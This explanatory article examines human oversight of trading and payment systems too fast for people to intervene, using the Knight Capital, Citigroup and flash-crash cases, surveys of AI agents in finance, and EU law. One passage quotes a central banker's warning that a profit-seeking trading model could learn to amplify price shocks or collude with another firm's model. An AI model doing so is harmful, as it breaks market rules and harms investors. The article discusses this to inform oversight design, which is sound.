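# Human oversight of economic decisions that algorithms make faster than people can intervene

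## Which economic decisions are made too fast for a person to step in?

Human oversight of automated economic decisions means the ways people approve, monitor, limit, stop or answer for what software does with money. The software may buy and sell shares, quote prices, release payments or move savings between accounts. Algorithmic trading, in which software decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human input, spread through stock markets in the 1990s and 2000s. The newest systems are AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step.

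Speed makes human oversight hard. Intervention time is the time from the start of a fault until someone or something stops it. It has a minimum when a person has to stop the fault, because they must notice it, work out what it is and then act. Some automated decisions leave enough time for this, but others are complete before the person notices anything.

### How an order reaches the market

A trading firm's software reads the exchange's data feed, a stream of messages reporting each new quote and trade, and compares the prices with a rule, such as buying below a certain price or selling a large holding in small pieces over the afternoon. When the market meets the rule's condition, the software creates an order specifying the share, the direction, the quantity and usually the worst price the firm will accept. An automatic check called a pre-trade control can block the order before it reaches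 the market, for instance if the quantity is far too large. Otherwise the order goes to the exchange's matching engine, the program that keeps the list of waiting offers to buy and sell (the order book). If the order can trade at the price of a waiting order on the other side, the engine pairs the two and a trade happens. If not, it joins the queue behind orders at better prices and earlier orders at the same price. The exchange reports the change on its data feed, where every other firm's software reads it.

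People wrote the rule and chose the thresholds in the control. Nobody touches the order itself.

A market maker is a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell. It might bid £9.99 for a share and offer it at £10.01, earning two pence when it buys from one customer and sells to another. Its quotes give the market liquidity, which is the ease with which people can trade an asset without moving its price much. The market maker can lose money if the share's value changes before it updates its quotes. Suppose news lifts the value to £10.05. Anyone who buys at the old £10.01 gains four pence at the market maker's expense, so its software races to cancel the offer before other firms' software can take it. The exchange's matching engine handles the messages in order of arrival. Winning such races is part of high-frequency trading, a form of algorithmic trading that relies on very low delay and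 sends many orders held for very short times. Firms rent space for their computers inside the exchange's data centre because even light takes about ten microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel three kilometres.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, measures the races using message data from the London Stock Exchange. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only the winners, these data also record the losers' orders and cancellations that came too late and failed. Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies, had about one race per minute per share, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for roughly a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average prize was about half a tick, a tick being the smallest step by which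 a price can move. The data come from 2015 and from one exchange, but nothing since has given firms a reason to slow down. Having a person decide whether to cancel a single quote would be useless even if it were possible, because so little is at stake, so any oversight at this speed has to apply to the program and its settings.

An AI agent works to a different clock. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a review of the research, contrast a classical algorithm, which executes a strategy that people fixed beforehand, with an agent that watches the market, changes its strategy as conditions change and coordinates with other agents, in pursuit of objectives that human managers specify. In the standard mathematical version, the agent learns a policy, a rule that turns the state of the market into an action, so as to maximise

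E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ ], where Rₜ = rₜ / σₜ

Here rₜ is the return in period t, σₜ is price volatility, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Dividing by volatility means that a gain in a turbulent market gives the agent a smaller reward than the same gain in a calm one. Because people choose the reward and the agent finds the trades, the agent is harder to oversee than a fixed rule. An engineer who reads "cancel the offer if the futures price rises by two ticks" knows what the program will do next, but nobody can predict the agent's trades by reading its reward function.

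Agents built on large language models are also slow compared with high-frequency trading. They read news and company filings, reason in several steps and use other software, which takes seconds and often minutes. The memory of FinMem, one of the designs that Aldridge and colleagues review, reflects this pace, with daily news in a shallow layer, quarterly reports in a middle one and annual reports in a deep one. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a private investor, Colin Edsman, who runs three agents from his laptop. One scans the market for promising shares, another checks his open positions each day before the close, and the third writes a weekly report. Once such an agent decides on a trade, though, the order goes through the same systems as any other, at the same speed.

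### From microseconds to weeks

*Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time* (Neil Johnson, Guannan Zhao, Eric Hunsader and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. In each one, the price ticked at least ten times in one direction before reversing and changed by more than 0.8%. Johnson and colleagues' benchmark for human response time was a chess grandmaster, who needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in trouble. Below about a second, the crashes and spikes became much more frequent and their sizes followed a different pattern, which Johnson and colleagues interpret as a shift from trading by people and machines together to trading by machines alone.

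This reading is open to dispute. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) traced most of the events it studied to a type of order that sweeps through one exchange's order book without regard to better prices elsewhere. If it is right, a single order can cause a spike without any ecology of machines. For oversight, the cause matters less than the duration, since on either account the price has usually reversed before anyone could respond.

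The table compares the speed of these events with that of slower decisions and of a person who might step in. The figures for people and AI agents are rough orders of magnitude.

| What happens | How long it takes | Room for a person |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders race for an outdated quote | 5–10 microseconds (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill) | None while it lasts |
| One share's price spikes or crashes and turns back | Under 1.5 seconds (Johnson and colleagues) | None while it lasts |
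| A person reacts to an alarm | About a second | Enough to press a button, if the person already knows which one |
| A bank delivers an instant payment | Up to 10 seconds under EU rules | The payer can decide beforehand; bank staff cannot inspect the payment on its way |
| An AI agent works out a trade | Seconds to minutes | A person can approve it, if there are few |
| A person diagnoses a fault in a trading system | Minutes, sometimes much longer | Comes before any considered remedy |
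| Depositors run on a bank | Hours to days | Managers and officials can confer |
| A central bank sets its interest rate | Weeks between meetings | Full deliberation |

Many hopes for human intervention fail because of the gap between the third row and the sixth. A person can hit a stop button in about a second, but finding out whether the problem lies in the program, the data feed or the market itself takes far longer, and pressing the button blindly may leave the firm with a large half-finished position. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, which gave the people watching very little time to understand what was happening.

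People may also be unable to step in because there are too many decisions to check, even if each one is slow enough. Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel* describes a private investor who trades a couple of times a month today and could make a large number of trades every day with an agent. She can read the reasoning behind two trades a month, but reviewing fifty a day at five minutes each would take her more than four hours.

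### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, as when an agent proposes selling 500 shares and waits. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Limits set in advance are rules that people choose and software enforces as fast as the decisions are made, such as a cap on the value of any one order or on the day's losses. A pre-trade control is one such limit. A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. It is a limit set in advance if software triggers it, and human-on-the-loop oversight if a person does. A circuit breaker is a market rule that pauses or restricts trading when prices move beyond a set limit, and it applies to every firm on the exchange.

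Only limits set in advance work at every speed in the table, because people make the judgement beforehand and the machine applies it. Their drawback is that people have to foresee what will go wrong. Approval and monitoring can catch a fault that nobody foresaw, but only when there is enough time for a person to step in.

Meaningful human oversight means that the person involved has the information, time, means and motive to change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum, Sebastian Biewer and colleagues, 2024) gives a closely related account, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It starts from the claim that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argues that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that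 fit the role.

Causal power corresponds to means, knowledge to information, and fitting intentions to motive. Time is not a separate item on their list, but at machine speed the other items depend on it. A trader with a perfect dashboard and a working stop button still has no useful knowledge of, or power over, an event that lasts 600 milliseconds. Hurry also weakens self-control and increases automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

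Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer meets their conditions exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A clerk who must approve an order every two seconds cannot know what she is approving, so on their account she is not responsible for it. The firm that designed the job therefore keeps all its responsibility even if it names her as the human in the loop.

### How much freedom AI agents have now

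High-frequency trading programs have always run without a person approving each order. Whether AI agents do the same is less settled, and the most detailed evidence on them comes from the UK. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England, the country's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

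Most of these agents advise. Of the 105 firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. These shares overlap because a firm could report several kinds. Only 2%, or two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions in real time with limited human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

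Firms reported using predefined rules about twice as often as human approval, so setting limits in advance already seems to be the more common way to let an agent act. This may not hold for agents that make economic decisions, because the most widely deployed agents were for office productivity and coding, where mistakes rarely move money.

The results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that changes in the respondents and the questions weaken comparison with 2024. Firms were also reporting on themselves to their own regulators, which gave them little incentive to disclose systems running without adequate human control.

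According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, against 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Controls were stronger before deployment than after it. According to DIGIT, only about half of firms had ongoing monitoring and only about half had periodic review, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies or principles. A person overseeing a system they do not understand, at a firm that does not monitor it, lacks the information to step in even when the decision is slow.

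The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The gap between these figures and the British 2% probably has much to do with what counts as autonomous. An agent that acts within preset rules is autonomous in one sense, and 46% of the British firms had one. In Hong Kong, the Securities and Futures Commission, the markets regulator, surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a Chinese-language report on the results, 30% of the institutions used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, including for some trading-related tasks.

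JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that the Chinese news site ifeng relayed (凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026)). Firms of this kind routinely use algorithmic trading, so speed is probably not their only objection. A fixed rule that acts in microseconds can be easier to trust than an agent that takes a minute, because its makers can test its behaviour beforehand. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and warned that this could change quickly (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

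Traders expect agentic trading to take a while to arrive. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that they cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have a stake in the question because agents could replace them. Michael Roberts, who runs corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, however, says in newmoney's *Οι AI agents μπαίνουν στα dealing rooms* that agents could be trading bonds at Wall Street banks within two years, with experienced staff still there to prevent uncontrolled behaviour. Corporate bonds already trade slowly. Barclays puts the electronic share of trading in US investment-grade corporate bonds at 45%, and dealers still do some of the rest by telephone, so an agent could speed the market up a good deal and still leave people time to review its trades.

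Private investors have gone further than the banks. Moomoo, a trading platform, opened to agents in April 2026, and its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, told the Hindustan Times that agents could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of the year. Robinhood, a US broker with 27 million customers, followed in May but limits the agent in advance to an account separate from the customer's main portfolio, while the German broker Scalable Capital, whose similar product connects accounts to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, keeps a human in the loop by asking the customer to confirm, according to a column in El Financiero, *El día que le pedí consejo a Steve Jobs* (2026).

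Regulators have begun to accept that people cannot approve everything agents do. At roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails (Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026)). Breeden went further in June, calling reliance on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". The Hong Kong regulator took a similar position when it announced its survey results, which will help it develop its approach to AI. HK01 reports that the regulator will focus on keeping people accountable through clear objectives, defined limits on a system's data access and actions, and effective ways to monitor and intervene. It wants these controls to match an application's powers and potential impact, and does not ask that a person approve every output or action.

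## How much damage is done before people stop a faulty system?

The damage from a faulty trading system depends on how fast it loses money and how long it runs. Stopping it takes four steps. Somebody must detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do and then act. As a rough formula,

loss ≈ r × (t_detect + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act)

where r is the average loss per minute and the four times add up to the intervention time. The formula is crude, because r changes as a fault develops and some losses come later, when the firm sells what it never meant to buy.

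Regulators have reconstructed four failures in enough detail to show how the time was spent. At Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, the fault lay inside one firm, which could stop it. The flash crash of 2010 and the upheaval in the US Treasury market in 2014 involved many firms at once, and nobody was in charge of them all.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

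Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server the switch still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it.

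The first signs came at 8:01 on the morning the scheme began, when an internal system started emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half in which they could have found the fault before it cost any money.

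After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders for them. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customer orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to the router. Over about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Almost as soon as the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, including trades the software could not match to a customer's order, the staff could not quickly tell where the new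 ones came from.

Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they spent most of the 45 minutes searching for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code running, and new orders set off Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess in most software failures.

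By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran. The table spreads the totals evenly over the 45 minutes, but the real pace was uneven and probably quickened after the failed repair.

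| Time before the router stops | Loss | Unwanted positions | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 | $2.5 million | 1,500 |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $150 million | 89,000 |
| 10 minutes | $100 million | $1.5 billion | 890,000 |
| 45 minutes (what happened) | $460 million | $6.65 billion | 4 million |

At this average pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. If Knight had connected the limit to the router, it might have lost only a few hundred thousand dollars that morning.

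Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders for other reasons. The penalty for the 2012 failure was $12 million, about what the router lost in 70 seconds. The case was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

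### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's failure began with a typing mistake by a trader in London who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen accepted either a value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed the value in the box for units. This created an order to sell 349 different shares worth a total of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

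Two regulators fined the firm, and their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) let readers reconstruct the events almost to the minute. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

| London time | What software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | | The team that watches the firm's own orders hands over to a desk that mainly watches clients' orders, because of staff leave |
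| 08:56 | Lists 711 warnings and blocks $248 billion of the basket | The trader overrides every warning that allows it, then clicks "OK" on a total of about $196 billion |
| 08:56–09:10 | Blocks another $7 billion, starts selling the rest in slices, suspends 242 orders worth $163 billion and issues 284 alerts | The covering desk does not react to the alerts, and the firm makes enquiries and checks newswires to find out why prices have moved |
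| 09:10 | Cancels the remaining orders | The trader discovers the mistake and cancels |
| 09:31 | | Another monitoring team emails the covering desk about the orders |

In those 14 minutes Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain stood just over 4% below its previous close. The firm lost $48 million, or about $3.4 million a minute, a third of Knight's rate.

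The automatic controls contained far more of the damage than people did, despite serious gaps. They stopped $255 billion before any of it reached the market. The selling algorithm also helped because it was designed to spread each sale over the rest of the day. The main gap was that the London desk had no block on a basket's total value, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. According to the PRA, that block would have stopped the entire order. London did have a limit for each stock in a basket, but it was $2 billion until Citigroup cut it to $250 million after the incident.

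The trader was a human in the loop, but the design of the warnings made oversight hard. All 711 appeared in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 reported blocks that the trader could not override, and the trader could dismiss the other 646 without scrolling down to read them. The next window showed a single total, $196 billion, and the trader had to click to continue, so the speed of the market did not prevent the trader from reading it.

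Monitoring also failed. The second monitoring team saw only eight of the 234 suspension alerts because its system had filtered out the rest. The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, received no reply, and followed up four hours later. The covering desk had also missed an important alert in May 2018, when it was handling a client's matching orders to buy and sell a large block of shares. It did not see that the exchange had rejected the sell order until the closing auction was over. The buying pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Staff had been working through alerts in sequence because the monitoring tool did not rank them by size.

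Detection thus took most of the intervention time at Citigroup. The trader probably needed little time for the other three steps, since the mistake was obvious once detected and the remedy was to cancel the order. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in previous years.

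### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

In the US flash crash of May 6, 2010, the software did what its owners had set it to do. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, jointly investigated the crash. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main share indices had already fallen by more than 4% that day when they dropped a further 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

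At 2:32 p.m. New York time on the day of the 2010 flash crash, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it already owned. It chose to sell through an algorithm instead of hiring an intermediary or entering the orders by hand. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size, which people had carried out partly by hand, had taken more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

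Under the 9% rule, the algorithm's selling could lead to more selling. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next, and if volume triples, so does the selling. High volume usually means that many people want to buy, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders selling contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

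At 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop. The mutual fund group's algorithm kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51.

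Individual shares were hit harder. As prices fell, they triggered safety thresholds in many trading firms' own systems, and the firms held back from trading, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* recounts. With so few real offers left, some trades went through at less than a penny a share and others at up to $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors who had told their brokers to sell automatically if a price fell far enough. The thresholds protected individual firms but together removed the liquidity that the rest of the market relied on.

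People made their important decisions before the sale began at 2:32, by choosing the algorithm's settings, the trading firms' thresholds and the exchange's rule for pausing. From then until the five-second pause, software did nearly everything.

### The dispute over what caused it

The SEC and CFTC staff traced the crash in the futures market to the mutual fund group's sale, made when traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. They did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

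Many people had suspected high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), tested how these traders behaved, using confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the accounts on each side. Among more than 15,000 accounts they identified those that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. For each group they estimated how its holdings changed from second to second:

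Δyₜ = α + φ Δyₜ₋₁ + δ yₜ₋₁ + Σᵢ₌₀²⁰ βᵢ (Δpₜ₋ᵢ / 0.25) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δyₜ is the change from the previous second, Δpₜ is the change in price, α is a constant, and εₜ is an error term. Dividing by 0.25 converts the price change into ticks. The βs measure how the group's buying and selling relates to price changes in the same second and in each of the previous 20 seconds. A negative δ means the group tends to return towards holding nothing.

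This relationship was the same for the high-frequency traders while prices fell during the crash as on the three previous days, but it changed for the market makers. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the 75,000 that the mutual fund group wanted to sell.

The traders may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, just as the price fell sharply again. The regression describes only how holdings and prices moved together, and Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about which caused which. Their data cover only completed trades, so they could not see orders that the traders cancelled. Their study is also not independent support for the official account, because SEC and CFTC staff had drawn on an early version of it.

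Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the mutual fund group's own trades. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, they argue that the link between the futures and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, may have broken down. Traders normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which spreads the pressure of a large sale from the futures market to the much wider share market. If the link broke, buyers of futures had to absorb more of the sale themselves.

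Sources also disagree about how aggressively the algorithm sold. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the algorithm never submitted orders that would trade immediately against waiting buy orders, which would mean it waited for buyers to accept its price. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price, and half were limit orders, which set the lowest price the seller will accept.

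The sale was large enough to matter, but it does not fully explain the crash, because the algorithm went on selling after 2:45 while the price recovered. A better explanation is that the sale hit a market with few buyers left and fast traders who would hold only small amounts. Aldridge and Krawciw, in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), draw a similar lesson from Kirilenko and colleagues' results, which is that each automated system can work as designed while the market as a whole becomes unstable. If the sale was decisive, one person at the mutual fund group could have prevented the crash by setting a price limit, but if the link between markets was decisive, nobody was in a position to see the fault or fix it.

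### The US Treasury market, 15 October 2014

The market for US government bonds is one of the largest in the world, worth $12.7 trillion at the time, and investors use the bonds' yields as a benchmark for other interest rates. At 8:30 that morning, official figures showed slightly weaker retail sales for September than expected, and yields fell, meaning that bond prices rose. An hour later, with no apparent news, prices shot up again and then fell all the way back. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues on the official investigation, places this round trip in a 12-minute window starting at 9:33. The ten-year bond's yield ranged over 37 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that day but closed only 6 below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer.

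The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other authorities, among them the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint staff report the following July. Even with nine months and data that no trader had seen on the day, they could not identify a single clear cause. They did find conditions that probably contributed. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists these as shifts in investors' positions and in their view of global risk, fewer orders waiting in the order book, and changes in the flow of orders and in how firms supplied liquidity.

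Anyone watching a price screen could see the swing, but months of work failed to identify its cause. Without a known cause, there was no particular system to switch off. The regulators also reported no loss comparable to Knight's or Citigroup's. Investors who sold near the top gained what their buyers lost.

### When a faster person would have helped

Knight could have avoided most of its loss if someone had acted sooner. Somebody who read one of the early emails and had the router checked would have prevented the loss entirely. After the market opened, disconnecting the router within five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million, at the average rate of $10 million a minute. Staff would not have needed unusual speed to do this, only permission to stop the router before anyone understood the fault. Their hesitation is understandable, since switching off a router that handles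 customers' orders also does harm, and somebody has to take the blame if the alarm turns out to be false. But only an automatic control could have kept the loss below a million dollars. The SEC pointed to an obvious one, a check comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it.

The trader at Citigroup had as much time as needed to read the total before clicking, and the monitoring teams had 14 minutes to respond, so speed was hardly the problem. More attentive people could have stopped the order, but a basket limit would have stopped it without relying on anyone to be attentive on a bank holiday.

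The sale behind the flash crash had been running for 13 minutes by 2:45, when, according to FOW, the most intense part of the crash began. A person at the mutual fund group who was watching the price could have paused the sale before then, but nobody could have done anything useful in the last 15 seconds before the exchange's safeguard took effect. The safeguard's five-second pause was too short for people to confer. If it helped, it was probably by giving other firms' software time to send new buy orders. In the Treasury market, people who reacted faster would still have had nothing specific to stop, and only a general pause or slowdown in trading could have given them time to respond.

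These cases show that understanding a fault can take much longer than noticing it, and AI agents are likely to widen the gap. Knight's technicians could read their fixed code line by line, and they still removed the wrong part. Agents have no fixed rules to read, and Aldridge and Krawciw point out that an outside supplier can also change the model underneath a trading strategy without setting off any of the firm's alarms. Slower diagnosis strengthens the case for stopping the system before looking for the cause. The cases cannot show how often people succeed in stopping a faulty system, because a fault caught after ten seconds rarely leads to an official report.

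## Can a person approve or monitor each decision?

Knight Capital's staff started looking for the fault only after the router had begun sending bad orders. A human in the loop would have seen each order before it went out. Supporters of this kind of review mostly defend it for reasons that have little to do with speed, even though it sounds like the natural remedy for software that acts too fast.

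### The case for a person in the loop

A person can notice when software faces a situation its makers did not expect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The agent found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The agent worked slowly enough for a shopkeeper to follow its decisions, and almost any shopkeeper would have rejected the fish order.

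Supporters also argue that a person can keep the system within the law, since an order can comply with all of a firm's limits and still be illegal. For example, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in an October 2024 speech that a trading model designed to make money could learn that it is profitable to amplify a price shock or collude with another firm's model (Breeden (2024), in *Engaging with the machine*). Someone who knows the rules on market manipulation might refuse such a trade, but recognising the scheme from one order at a time would be difficult.

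Legitimacy matters most to the people a decision affects. A family refused a mortgage may accept the decision more readily if someone with the power to change it has listened to them. This argument for human review is much weaker in share trading, where the buyer and seller usually don't know each other and both expect to deal with software.

Breeden also made an argument from responsibility in her speech. She conceded that human decisions can be as opaque as a model's, but said that "a person can be held to account". Only a third of the firms in the Bank's 2024 survey said they completely understood the AI they used, so a named person may be all a regulator can hold to account. But naming someone is not enough if, as Sterz and colleagues argue, an approver without knowledge or power bears no responsibility.

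### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still put their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

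Having a person approve decisions without really reviewing them does not satisfy Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, which makes it harder to avoid the article by having a clerk pass the score along. Article 22 has little bearing on trading, because an order to buy shares is usually not a decision about a particular person.

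Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets oversight requirements only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that halts it "in a safe state". This last condition is hard for a trading system to meet because a sudden stop can leave positions half-finished.

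Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. There, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a human on the loop can be enough. Compared with the definition of meaningful oversight, the article covers information and means fairly well. It does not cover how much time the overseer should have, and it covers little about motive beyond the reference to automation bias.

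*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is also still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

Trading systems appear to fall outside Article 14. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out the four high-risk uses that Annex III of the Act lists under essential services: deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring individuals' creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* exclude AI that decides whether to lend clients money against their securities to fund more trading, because such credit is not an essential service. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also excludes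 systems that detect financial fraud or calculate how much capital banks must hold. None of these texts mentions software that places orders. Trading firms' duty to monitor their algorithms in real time comes from separate market rules.

A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Article 14, to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could keep using an old credit-scoring model without meeting Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many AI agents will not count as high-risk, and that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

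The two laws do at least ask for a person where a person can cope. A lender can take a day over a mortgage.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a trading firm decided to have a person approve every order anyway. The number of reviews under way at any moment is

N = λ × s

where λ is the number of orders arriving each second and s is the length of a review in seconds. At 1,000 orders a second and 30 seconds a review, N is 30,000. That many people would have to be reviewing at once, without a pause. If each of them could spend only 80% of the day on reviews, the firm would need 37,500. These are not absurd volumes, since Knight's faulty router produced about 1,500 trades a second.

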